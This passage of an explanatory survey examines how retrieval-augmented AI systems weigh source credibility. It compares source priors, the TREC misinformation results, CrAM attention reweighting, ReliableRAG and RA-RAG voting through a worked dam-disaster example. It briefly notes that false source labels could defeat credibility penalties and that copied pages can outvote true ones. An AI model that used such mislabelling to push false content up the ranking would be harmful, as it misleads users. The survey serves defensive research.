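| Add credibility to the ranking score | 67.8% | 62.8 | 75.1% | 67.8 |
| Describe the source to the model | 73.2% | 68.0 | 79.9% | 73.1 |

Accuracy alone is misleading here because 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The F1 figures, on a scale of 100, average the results for true and false claims, and that system would score about 44. On both measures, describing the source helped a little, deleting low-rated sources changed almost nothing, and ranking by credibility made the answers worse. The effects are small. Llama got 11 more claims right with the descriptions and 22 fewer with the ranking.

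Ge and colleagues give plausible reasons for the loss. A trusted outlet may have published little on the exact question, so ranking it higher can push out a paragraph that answers it. Reducing a description of a source to one number also discards detail that a model could have used, such as a history of false reports on a particular subject. Removing the pages that make a false claim can leave the model without the claim it has to refute.

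MBFC's ratings were also incomplete. For sources that MBFC did not cover, the researchers had a language model search the web and write a description, but this brought no clear improvement. MBFC had flagged as unreliable only about 30% of the sources that carried misleading pages, so even a system that used its ratings perfectly would have had no warning about most of those pages. Human annotators considered 69.8% of the flagged sources trustworthy.

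### Ranking by type of source

Since no organisation rates every archive, journal and blog, some developers fall back on the type of source. They give each type a fixed score, called a source prior, and multiply it by the similarity between the document and the question:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

Here *s_d* is the type of source that document *d* comes from and *λ* is the prior for that type. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set the priors by hand to 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government documents, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for documents of unknown origin and 0.30 for AI-written text. They chose these values as reasonable assumptions about health information.

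For the five Orlav passages, with the inquest record counted as a government document, the formula gives:

| Passage | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, peer-reviewed history | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.741 |
| B, inquest record | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 |
| C, blog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| D, user post copying C | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.352 |
| E, AI-written page copying C | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.258 |

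The model received C, D and E when the ranking used similarity alone. Now it receives A, B and C, with the two accounts of a deadly failure first. The blog still ranks third because the model receives three documents and the index holds only two trustworthy ones on the subject.

Suppose the index also holds passage F, a 1957 government communiqué that announces a controlled release of water and no deaths. Its similarity is 0.85 and its prior, as a government document, is 0.90, so it scores 0.765 and ranks first. The blog drops out of the top three, but the model now receives the same denial from a more authoritative source.

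Changing the prior doesn't solve this. The inquest and the communiqué are both government documents, so they share one prior, and the communiqué will outrank the inquest at any value because its wording is closer to the question. To push the communiqué out of the top three, the developer would have to lower the prior for government documents below about 0.41. That would remove the inquest too, and the model would receive the history, the blog and the user post that copies the blog.

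A government can be a good source on most subjects and a bad one on its own failures. A historian would ask who wrote each document and what they stood to lose. The label "government" covers both a coroner taking evidence from witnesses and a ministry defending its dam, though their positions are very different. Separating them takes another kind of check, such as comparing the documents' claims with one another.

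### Testing the formula

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents, ten of which were false and written to resemble the test questions. For each of ten queries, the system found the 15 most similar documents, reordered them by the formula and kept the top five. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

This apparently large gain is in relevance, which here means being on the right topic, whether or not the document is true. Trusted types of source are not generally more on topic, so much of the gain may come from how the researchers put the collection together. With only ten queries, they did no significance tests and describe the results as exploratory.

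The share of false documents in the top five fell only slightly, from 0.32 (16 of 50 places) to 0.28 (14 of 50). The number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every query still had at least one false document in its top five. The drop was this small even though the researchers had labelled all ten false documents as user posts or AI-written text, the types with nearly the lowest priors.

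A likely reason is that the formula only reorders what the similarity search has found, which is also why the blog kept third place in the Orlav example. If few of the 15 candidates are both trusted and close to the question, false documents fill the remaining places. The researchers themselves blame the way documents on each topic were distributed. They suggest checking what a document claims as well as where it comes from.

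They also tried two refinements, and both could make the Orlav case worse. In the first, a document gains some credibility from its three nearest neighbours in the index, up to a total of 1, so a low-rated document has more room to rise. If the blog's neighbours were D, E and F, each at a similarity of 0.9, its prior would rise from 0.50 to about 0.64, while the history could gain no more than 0.05. The effect in the test was marginal.

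The second refinement adjusts the priors after each query according to which types of source proved useful. The researchers simulated this feedback with the correct labels, which a real system would not have. After ten health queries, the prior for government documents had risen from 0.90 to 0.995 and the prior for peer-reviewed work from 0.95 to 1.00. With these priors, the communiqué would score 0.846 and the history 0.780, so the communiqué's lead would grow from 0.024 to 0.066. A ministry's account of its own dam would thus be rated more credible because government agencies had given sound advice on vaccines.

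All of this assumes that the labels are correct. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave false documents labels of more trustworthy types, the formula was less effective at ranking them low, and the researchers warn that anyone who knew about the priors could use false labels to get around the penalty. If the AI-written Orlav page carried a peer-reviewed label, it would score 0.817 and come first, ahead of even the communiqué. Mislabeling could also happen by accident, because software that guesses the type from a page's layout could mistake a well-formatted page for a journal article.

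Labels can also cause a good source to rank too low. Suppose a local history society had scanned the inquest record and put it online without any information about its origin. The system would treat it as unknown, with a prior of 0.35 and a score of 0.245, and rank it last of the six, below the AI-written page. Small archives often publish this way, so the mistake would tend to push down records that could correct a false account.

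### The TREC Health Misinformation Track

Researchers had tested ranking by credibility on a much larger scale before AI-written answers became common. Each year, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards agency NIST, gives every participating research group the same documents and questions and compares their search systems. Its Health Misinformation Track ran from 2019 to 2022.

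Each topic in the track was a question about a treatment, such as whether an ankle brace helps to heal Achilles tendonitis. (According to the evidence, it doesn't.) Assessors judged whether each document was useful for the question, correct in its answer and credible. A helpful document was all three. A document that was useful but incorrect counted as harmful, because a reader might act on it. *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (Schlicht, Magnossão de Paula and Rosso, 2021) quotes the guidelines, under which assessors were to treat advertising, personal blogs and claims against well-known medical consensus as not credible.

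The track needed a measure that would punish harmful results as well as reward helpful ones, and it used one called compatibility. The organisers construct an ideal ranking with the most helpful documents at the top, then measure how closely the system's ranking resembles it. The comparison rests on a formula called rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO}(R,I)=(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}p^{\,i-1}\,\frac{|R_{1:i}\cap I_{1:i}|}{i}$$

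*R* is the system's ranking and *I* the ideal one. At each depth *i*, the fraction is the share of documents that the two rankings have in common down to that depth. The number *p*, which is below 1, makes each further depth count for less, so agreement near the top matters most. In the Orlav example, the ideal ranking starts with A and B. The order by similarity shares no documents with it at depths one to three, while the order by source type matches it fully at depths one and two.

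The organisers then do the same with an ideal ranking of the most harmful documents. A good system scores high on helpful compatibility and low on harmful compatibility, and subtracting the harmful score from the helpful one gives a single figure. Both scores are needed because a system can also score low on harmful compatibility by finding almost nothing of either kind, as one 2021 entry did, with a harmful compatibility of 0.022 and a helpful compatibility of 0.006.

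The 2020 track used news articles from the first four months of that year and asked questions about COVID-19. In *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021), Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues retrieved 1,000 articles per question by relevance, then reordered the top of the list in several ways. They estimated credibility from a page's readability, styling code, type of web address and PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to it. They also trained a model to detect an article's stance, or whether it agreed or disagreed with a given statement, and moved articles that contradicted the correct answer down the list.

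| Ranking, 2020 | Harmful compatibility | Helpful compatibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.145 | 0.407 | 0.263 |
| Top 200 reordered by credibility | 0.083 | 0.339 | 0.257 |
| Top 200 reordered by stance | 0.109 | 0.387 | 0.278 |

Reordering by credibility cut harmful compatibility by 43%, the team's largest reduction. But it also cut helpful compatibility by 17%, and because helpful compatibility started higher, the difference between the two slightly worsened. Reordering by stance removed less harm but kept more of the helpful articles, so its overall result was better. All the team's rankings still had higher harmful compatibility than that year's median entry, which scored 0.075.

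The credibility features may partly explain why helpful articles suffered. Readability, design and incoming links favour professional, popular websites, so a correct page on a plain, little-visited site scores badly on all of them. An old digitised record probably would too.

The result for stance needs a larger qualification because the track supplied the correct answer to each question, and the Copenhagen team used it to decide which articles to move down. A search engine that already had the correct answer would have little need to rank documents by whether they agreed with it. The 2020 results show that a system can recognise which side an article takes, but not that it can find out which side is right.

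In 2021 the track moved to about a billion web pages on all subjects, and automatic entries could not use the answers. Ordinary keyword search produced a ranking closer to a list of the most harmful pages (harmful compatibility 0.144) than to a list of the most helpful ones (helpful compatibility 0.122).

Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), a team from Geneva, came second among the automatic entries with the system described in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*. It combined ten models for relevance, stance and credibility, and gave each document points according to its rank in each model's list. Their best entry scored 0.136 for helpful compatibility and 0.095 for harmful compatibility. The difference was 0.041, compared with 0.043 for the top entry and −0.022 for keyword search.

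The team then tested its models one by one, and a reranker trained only to recognise relevant passages had a difference of 0.053, higher than any automatic entry in the contest. Most of the combined system's gain may therefore have come from better relevance ranking, and judgements about credibility and stance were not necessary for it. Relevance scoring may help here, even though it misses small factual changes, because on the open web a page that answers a medical question directly and in detail is probably right more often than one that merely repeats its keywords.

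Rating the quality of the writing did no better. Schlicht and colleagues trained a model on criteria that medical journalists use, such as whether an article discusses a treatment's costs and compares it with the alternatives. Reordering results by these criteria lowered harmful compatibility from 0.104 to 0.102 at best, and lowered helpful compatibility from 0.134 to 0.109. An article can meet these criteria and still be wrong about whether the treatment works.

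Because the Geneva team did not have the correct answers, its system decided which stance to favour by a majority vote among the retrieved documents, and moved those on the losing side down the ranking. A list of credible websites broke ties. This works when most of the retrieved pages are right, but four of the six Orlav passages report a harmless release of water and only two report a disaster. The system would therefore take the denial as correct and move the history and the inquest to the bottom.

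## Telling the model how far to trust each passage

If a system wrongly deletes a passage or ranks it too low, that passage can no longer correct the answer. Another approach keeps doubtful passages in the model's input but reduces their influence on the answer. Ge and colleagues got their best results this way, by placing a description of each source beside its text. The approach needs a credibility score for each passage and a way to make the model use it. Researchers have mostly worked on making models use the scores and assumed that good scores will be available.

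### Labels in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the score into the prompt, for example by putting the words "low credibility" before a passage, and tell the model to take it into account. Any developer can do this, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Models differ greatly in how well they use such labels. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on trivia questions from TriviaQA, giving them four Wikipedia passages and one false passage for each question. When the models were also given credibility scores for the passages, which were always correct, the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 36.8% to 53.5% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. It rose only from 25.0% to 27.4% for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, and fell from 28.0% to 23.1% for Meta's older Llama 2 13B.

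Models also respond to the name of a source, even when they are given no score. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, each labelled with the name of an invented source. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

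Repeating a claim overrode this order. When two social media users gave one value and a government agency gave another, all 13 models switched to the users' value. They also switched when the same table appeared twice under one user's name, but they kept the government's value when a single table carried both users' names. The repeated text therefore mattered more than the additional source.

Telling the models to assess each source and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, training and a credibility instruction together cut the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 percentage points when a government and a social media user disagreed.

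For the Orlav question, the labels "blog", "user post" and "AI-written" might not offset the effect of the same story appearing three times. Newer models may be less swayed by repetition, since Chen and colleagues found that repeating one source hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash.

### Training a model to use the labels

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, can teach a model to heed labels that it would otherwise mostly disregard. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call their version credibility-aware generation. (This is a different team from the Pan and colleagues who mixed fake documents into large collections in 2023.)

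The researchers started with existing sets of questions and documents. A retriever scored whole documents and single sentences by relevance, and the researchers used the scores to label each text as high, medium or low credibility. They then gave GPT-3.5 each question with the labelled texts and the correct answer, and it wrote an explanation that used the labels to reach the answer. They trained three smaller models to produce these explanations.

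One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Each question came with real news articles and fake ones, written by language models, that supported a wrong option. The table shows the share of correct answers when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
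| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% | not tested |

Without labels, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Labels alone helped the two Llama models very little, but fine-tuning more than doubled their scores.

The labels in the training examples recorded only relevance, not truth, yet the trained models handled fake news better. They had apparently learned to follow the labels regardless of what those labels measured. This makes the method flexible, but a model trained this way would probably follow a wrong label just as readily.

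In the test, the label combined three ratings:

$$\text{Cred}=\min\big(\max(R-\lfloor T/\theta\rfloor,\,1),\;S\big)$$

*R* is relevance and *S* is the reliability of the source, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). *T* is the time between the document's publication and the question, and *θ* is the period for which news on the subject stays current. A document loses one level of relevance for each full period *θ* in *T*, and its label is the lower of this adjusted relevance and *S*.

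Pan and colleagues applied the age penalty to questions about current news, where it makes sense. A language model chose the period *θ* for each question, up to a maximum of six months. Under that rule, a 1957 inquest record would be more than 130 periods old. It would get the lowest label, as would a peer-reviewed history from the 1990s. A system that answers both news and historical questions would need a way to determine when to turn the penalty off.

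Pan and colleagues also tried deleting the documents labelled low. With fake news, ChatGPT scored 29.1% this way, compared with 40.8% when it kept all the articles and saw the labels. This may be because a true article can also be labelled low for poor relevance, and deletion removes it altogether. With outdated news, deletion was better, at 76.9% compared with 67.3%. Keeping doubtful documents therefore seems most useful when the labels are unreliable.

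The researchers tested ideal labels, marking passages that contained the necessary evidence as high and all others as low. With these labels, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.4 points higher on average over three sets of questions than with the retriever's labels.

### Turning down the attention

Deng and colleagues' CrAM method changes how much weight the model gives each passage as it writes the answer, without retraining the model.

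A language model reads text as tokens. Components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes to what the model computes next. Each head's weights add up to 1. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads with different functions. CrAM lowers the weights on tokens from doubtful passages, but only in the heads that contribute most to false claims in answers.

It first converts each passage's credibility score *sᵢ* to a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies the attention weights by the result and rescales them to add up to 1 again:

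$$\bar{s}_i=\frac{s_i-\min(S)}{\max(S)-\min(S)},\qquad a_k^{*}=\frac{a_k\,\bar{s}_k}{\sum_j a_j\,\bar{s}_j}$$

Here *S* is the set of scores for all the passages, *aₖ* is a head's weight on token *k*, and *s̄ₖ* is the converted score of the passage containing that token. Tokens outside the passages, such as those in the question, keep a score of 1.

In the Orlav example, suppose that an attention head puts 0.20 of its weight on the question, 0.20 on the history, 0.10 on the inquest and 0.50 on the blog. If the history, inquest and blog have scores of 9, 8 and 3, their converted scores are 1, 0.83 and 0. After rescaling, the question and the history each get about 0.41 of the weight, the inquest gets about 0.17 and the blog gets none.

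The formula always gives the lowest-scored passage a weight of zero, even if its score is good. With scores of 9, 8 and 7, the passage scored 7 would get no weight in this head, though it can still affect the answer through the heads that CrAM leaves unchanged. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so a developer would need a separate rule.

Deng and colleagues choose the heads as follows:

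1. Take a question and give the model several true passages and one false passage that supports a wrong answer. Record the probability *P₀* that the model gives the wrong answer.
2. Change a single head so that it puts no weight on the false passage, and record the new probability *P₁*.
3. Subtract to get the head's indirect effect, *IE = P₀ − P₁*. If the probability of the wrong answer falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the effect is 0.05.
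4. Repeat this for every head, average each head's effect over 100 questions, and rank the heads.
5. Use another 100 questions to find how many of the top heads to change.
6. For each new question, score the passages, change the weights in the chosen heads only, and let the model answer.

According to *CrAM* (2024), a longer preprint of the same paper, ten questions are enough to rank the heads well, and the preparation takes less than 43 minutes on one graphics processor. Selecting heads matters a great deal for some models. When the researchers changed every head in Llama 3 8B, its exact matches on TriviaQA fell from 64.4% to 51.5%, while Llama 2 13B's score hardly changed.

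With perfect credibility scores for the passages, CrAM raised Llama 3 8B's score on TriviaQA from 36.8% to 64.4% when one false passage was included. The model scored 64.3% with clean passages alone. On Natural Questions, it scored 33.1% with clean passages and 36.9% with CrAM and the false passage.

Adding false passages to a clean set can't normally improve the results. Deng and colleagues suspected that many of their false passages named the correct answer in order to deny it, for example by saying that the first physics Nobel went to Einstein and not Röntgen. When they blanked out the correct answers and repeated the test, CrAM scored 33.8%, close to its result on the clean set, so the denials had helped it a little but it did not depend on them.

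The researchers also tested CrAM with scores from GPT-3.5, which they told to rate each passage from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. Given a random true passage and a random false one, GPT-3.5 scores the true one higher about 80% of the time, a measure called AUC, while guessing would give 50%. With these scores, Llama 3 8B reached 62.2% on TriviaQA with CrAM, 57.7% when the system deleted low-scored passages and 49.5% with the scores in the prompt.

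TriviaQA's questions cover well-known facts, which makes it relatively easy for a model to score passages from memory. Llama 3 8B answered 55.7% of the questions correctly with no documents. A model whose training data did not cover the Orlav disaster has little basis for scoring the blog and the inquest record.

### Scoring single facts

A document can be mostly accurate but wrong on one point, which a single score for the whole text can't show. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into single statements and scores each one. The method is designed for multi-hop questions, which need facts from two or more documents, so one wrong fact early on can cause errors in the rest of the reasoning.

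ReliableRAG starts by having a language model rewrite each document as triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. From the Orlav inquest it might extract (Orlav dam, failed in, 1957). Another model scores each triple for credibility from 0 to 10, by considering whether the subject and object are real and whether the stated relation between them holds. This happens before the system answers the question. The system then combines credibility with relevance:

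$$R=\alpha\cdot\text{relevance}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{credibility}$$

Relevance is the cosine similarity of the triple to the question and any facts already chosen, taken together. Jiang and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0 to 1 and settled on 0.4, which gives credibility somewhat more weight than relevance.

Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, a triple from the Orlav blog has a relevance of 0.90 and a credibility of 0.30, and one from the inquest has a relevance of 0.70 and a credibility of 0.90. The blog's triple scores 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.54, and the inquest's scores 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.82. But if the scoring model has no information about Orlav and gives both a credibility of 0.50, the blog's triple scores 0.66 and the inquest's 0.58, so the false claim ranks first because it is more relevant.

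The system next builds reasoning chains, short sequences of triples that together answer the question. At each step, a language model receives the highest-scoring triples as a multiple-choice list, where option A means the chain already contains enough to answer. The system extends the chain with the most probable options, so several versions can grow at once. Each chain's confidence is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so two choices at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Only the most confident chains continue to the next step. In the tests, chains longer than four triples brought no improvement.

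One test question was which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. A false document identified the character as Mickey Mouse. ReliableRAG first chose a triple linking Harris's deal to Donald Duck, then one giving 1934 as the year Donald Duck was created, and the model answered correctly.

The model that writes the answer receives only the text of the chosen triples, about 156 tokens per question for Llama 3 8B compared with 580 for the ordinary system. ReliableRAG therefore gives the model much less doubtful text than a labelled prompt or CrAM does, but it also removes context that a historian would want. For example, "The ministry announced that nobody died" is a true statement about the ministry, but the extraction could turn it into (1957 release, deaths, none). A second version sends the original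 documents behind the chosen triples instead, which restores the context along with any errors in it.

### Perfect scores and estimated scores

Jiang and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 questions from HotPotQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. Without protection, Llama 3 8B got 49.9% exact matches with clean documents and 19.3% with false text added.

The researchers write in an appendix that they added three false documents to each question, but in the caption of the main results they give the number as one. One is almost certainly right for these results, because later comparisons repeat the same 53.4% for ReliableRAG and again list one false document. Three is probably the total they wrote for each question, for a separate experiment in which they varied the number. Deng and colleagues, whose procedure they followed, also wrote three and used one in their main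 test.

| Method, with one false document | Perfect scores | Scores from a model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 9.9 |
| Deleting low-scored documents | not applicable | 38.6% | – |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 17.4 |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% | 13.1 |

"Perfect" means that every true document scored 10 and every false one scored 1, which no real system could know in advance. The estimated scores came from a language model, GLM-4-Flash, which rated the documents and triples. CrAM beat the plain prompt with perfect scores but was the worst of the four methods with the estimated ones. Better scores would help more than a better way to use them, because switching from perfect to estimated scores lowered every method's result by about 10 to 17 points, while the choice of method made a difference of 5 points with perfect scores.

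The type of question probably explains CrAM's large loss. GLM-4-Flash separated true documents from false ones slightly better than GPT-3.5 had in the earlier test, with an AUC of 0.86, yet CrAM lost 17.4 points here and only 2.2 on TriviaQA. A trivia answer often appears in several passages, so the model can do without one of them. But a multi-hop answer can depend on a single document, and CrAM may give that document no weight if it has the lowest score.

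GLM-4-Flash was much worse at scoring triples, with an AUC of 0.67. This somewhat understates its ability, because the test counts true statements in false documents as false. But a short statement gives a scorer less information than a page does, which limits the benefit of scoring facts one by one.

The estimated scores added little in a comparison within ReliableRAG. A version with no scoring step got 37.8% on HotPotQA, 2.5 points below the full system with GLM-4-Flash's scores. On two other sets of multi-hop questions, the scores added 2.3 points on MuSiQue, but the version without scoring did slightly better on 2WikiMultiHopQA (30.1% compared with 29.9%). Most of ReliableRAG's advantage over an unprotected system therefore came from breaking the documents into facts and linking them, which helps with multi-hop questions whether or not any document is false. With perfect scores, the scoring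 step added 15.6 points on HotPotQA.

Stronger scoring models help. In a simplified version without the chains, exact matches on HotPotQA rose from 34.4% with GLM-4-Flash to 41.3% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model from Alibaba. That 6.9-point gain is about as large as the gap between the best and worst methods in the table when they use estimated scores, though Jiang and colleagues describe the differences between scorers as relatively small.

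*CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the others, so it needs no human ratings. But in the Orlav index, the blog and its two copies could score highest because they would agree closely with one another.

### Small models and newer ones

The tests of credibility-aware generation, CrAM and ReliableRAG mostly used open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024, to write the answers. The results show that these models can use accurate scores when a developer trains them to, changes their attention or selects their evidence. The tests didn't measure how much the scores would help larger, newer models, which may already do some weighing of sources themselves or may make errors that a label doesn't fix. CrAM needs access to the attention weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

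The false documents in the tests were also unusual, because language models wrote them as short texts that argued for one wrong answer. The true documents came from Wikipedia or, in the test of credibility-aware generation, from established news websites. In Deng and colleagues' test, the false documents were written as CNN news reports, so a scorer could have recognised them partly by their style. A distorted account of the past may contain no false sentences but leave out the deaths or quote only the officials, and it would not get a lower truthfulness score for that.

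The evidence on newer models is less direct. In *ConflictScore* (2026), models assessed how trustworthy their retrieved documents were before rewriting their answers to questions about common misconceptions. The score of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19, though it had little room to improve.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, consider the quality of evidence when sources disagree. Each model read a workplace chat in which four people estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. Sometimes one person's message included a statistic that was impossible for the study it described. For example, an analyst claimed to know a rate to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400 customers, but that precision would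 require a sample in the millions.

When the models saw this claim alone and were asked to review the statistics, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, where the other people disagreed with the analyst, the impossible statistic raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as a valid one did. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the precision suspicious and wrote "Something seems off", but still estimated 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the 82% or so that the others gave. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their research agents, which relied on documents that the same models had rejected when asked to check them.

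The researchers then added instructions to the prompt. A general request to evaluate all the sources critically had almost no effect. A request to check that each source's numbers were consistent lowered most models' reliance on impossible statistics, but usually lowered their reliance on valid ones about as much. A third prompt was a checklist of the exact kinds of flaw. The table shows how closely the models followed the analyst, where 0 means the estimate matched the other sources and 1 means it matched the analyst's.

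| Model | Impossible statistic: no checklist | Impossible statistic: checklist | Valid statistic: no checklist | Valid statistic: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

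Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist made models more sceptical of everything rather than more discerning. The figures partly support this, since both larger Claude models also gave valid evidence less weight. But the gap between reliance on valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, and GPT-5.4 cut its reliance on impossible statistics by almost half but hardly changed its use of valid ones. Specific instructions can therefore help some models tell valid evidence from flawed evidence, though a developer would rarely know in advance which flaw to name.

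## Comparing retrieved documents with one another

Outside ratings don't cover most archives, blogs and local websites, and a prompt that warns about flaws helps only when someone knows which flaw to name. A system can also compare the documents it has retrieved. If four pages written independently put a death toll in the hundreds and a fifth puts it at zero, the fifth is probably wrong, even if nobody has rated any of the five. Researchers have used this idea to take votes across sources, find the largest group of documents that agree, run debates between copies of a model, and link individual claims in a graph. Comparison works only if the documents are independent, and web pages often copy one another.

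### Letting sources vote

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, a system that estimates a source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. An ordinary system pools all its documents, while RA-RAG has the model answer the question once per source, using only that source's documents. A source can be anything from a news site to a single social media account.

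The prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" if the documents contain nothing relevant, but models often answer anyway. Given irrelevant documents, Llama 3 8B declined only 51% of the time. The researchers added a program that replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the documents don't support it, which raised the figure to 91%. They then used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018". The group with the largest total weight wins:

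$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{u}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=u)$$

Here *N* is the number of sources, *vᵢ* is the weight of source *i*, and *ŷᵢ* is the answer the model gave from that source. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if that answer is *u* and 0 if it isn't.

The weights come from a stage that runs before any user asks a question. A developer writes check questions based on the documents in the collection. For a document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, the question might be "What causes COVID-19?" The system then does the following:

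1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each check question, treat the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. For each source, calculate *ŵ*, the share of its answers that match the "correct" ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Set the source's new weight to *v = Nŵ − 1*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing.

The researchers adapted this procedure from work on combining the judgements of crowd workers. A source that guessed at random among *N* possible answers would match about 1/*N* of the time, and the formula gives it a weight of zero. A source that does worse gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

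One question in the tests of RA-RAG was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six simulated sources, two gave November 2018, one gave the correct November 2017, and three had no answer. A majority vote among the three that answered picks 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and of the right one at 0.89. The formula gives the wrong answer a score of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and the right one a score of 4.34.

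For a harder test, Hwang and colleagues created nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. RA-RAG used 200 questions to estimate the sources' reliability and answered another 1,400. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
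|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Even with seven unreliable sources out of nine, RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew every source's true reliability.

It could do this because the false answers rarely agreed. The researchers wrote nine different wrong answers to each question, and each unreliable source picked one at random. They made the true documents by having GPT-4o-mini reword Wikipedia passages, so the reliable sources were in effect copies of one text. With seven unreliable sources, the settings imply about 3.9 false answers and 1.5 true ones to an average question. The false answers lose because they are split among nine versions. If they had all been the same, they would usually have won, and RA-RAG would have rated the wrong sources as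 reliable.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates for two politicians were 0.175 and 0.539, compared with true figures of 0.165 and 0.606 based on PolitiFact's verdicts. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure 0.738. The estimates are good, but news coverage of a politician's claims often includes reports of the fact-checks themselves. The researchers say the method suits news with plenty of fact-checking and is hard to apply to specialised topics, so it would be hard to apply to a dam failure in 1957.

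### Three copies against two records

The Orlav documents are an example of how copying affects the vote. Suppose the five sources are A to E and the system asks ten check questions. The blog (C) and its two copies (D and E) give the same answer every time. The history (A) and the inquest record (B) also agree with each other, but they match the other three on only four questions, so they are outnumbered three to two on the other six.

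In the first round every source has a weight of 1, so the copies win the six disputed questions by three votes to two, and the system takes their answers as correct. C, D and E therefore match the accepted answers on all ten questions, so *ŵ* = 1.0 and *v* = 5 × 1.0 − 1 = 4. A and B match on four, so *ŵ* = 0.4 and *v* = 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. When a user asks what happened in 1957, the false account wins by 12 to 2. Another round gives the same weights, because the copies win the disputed questions by 12 to 2 as well.

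| Source | Five sources: *ŵ* | Five sources: *v* | Copies counted once: *ŵ* | Copies counted once: *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, peer-reviewed history | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B, inquest record | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C, blog | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D, user post copying C | 1.0 | 4 | counted with C | – |
| E, AI-written page copying C | 1.0 | 4 | counted with C | – |

If the system counts C, D and E as one source, *N* falls to 3 and the result reverses. A and B now win the disputed questions by two votes to one, so each gets a weight of 3 × 1.0 − 1 = 2. The blog and its copies together get 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the true account wins by 4 to 0.2. Both calculations use the same documents and check questions, and only the count of sources changed. RA-RAG doesn't work out that count itself, because a developer decides how to divide the collection.

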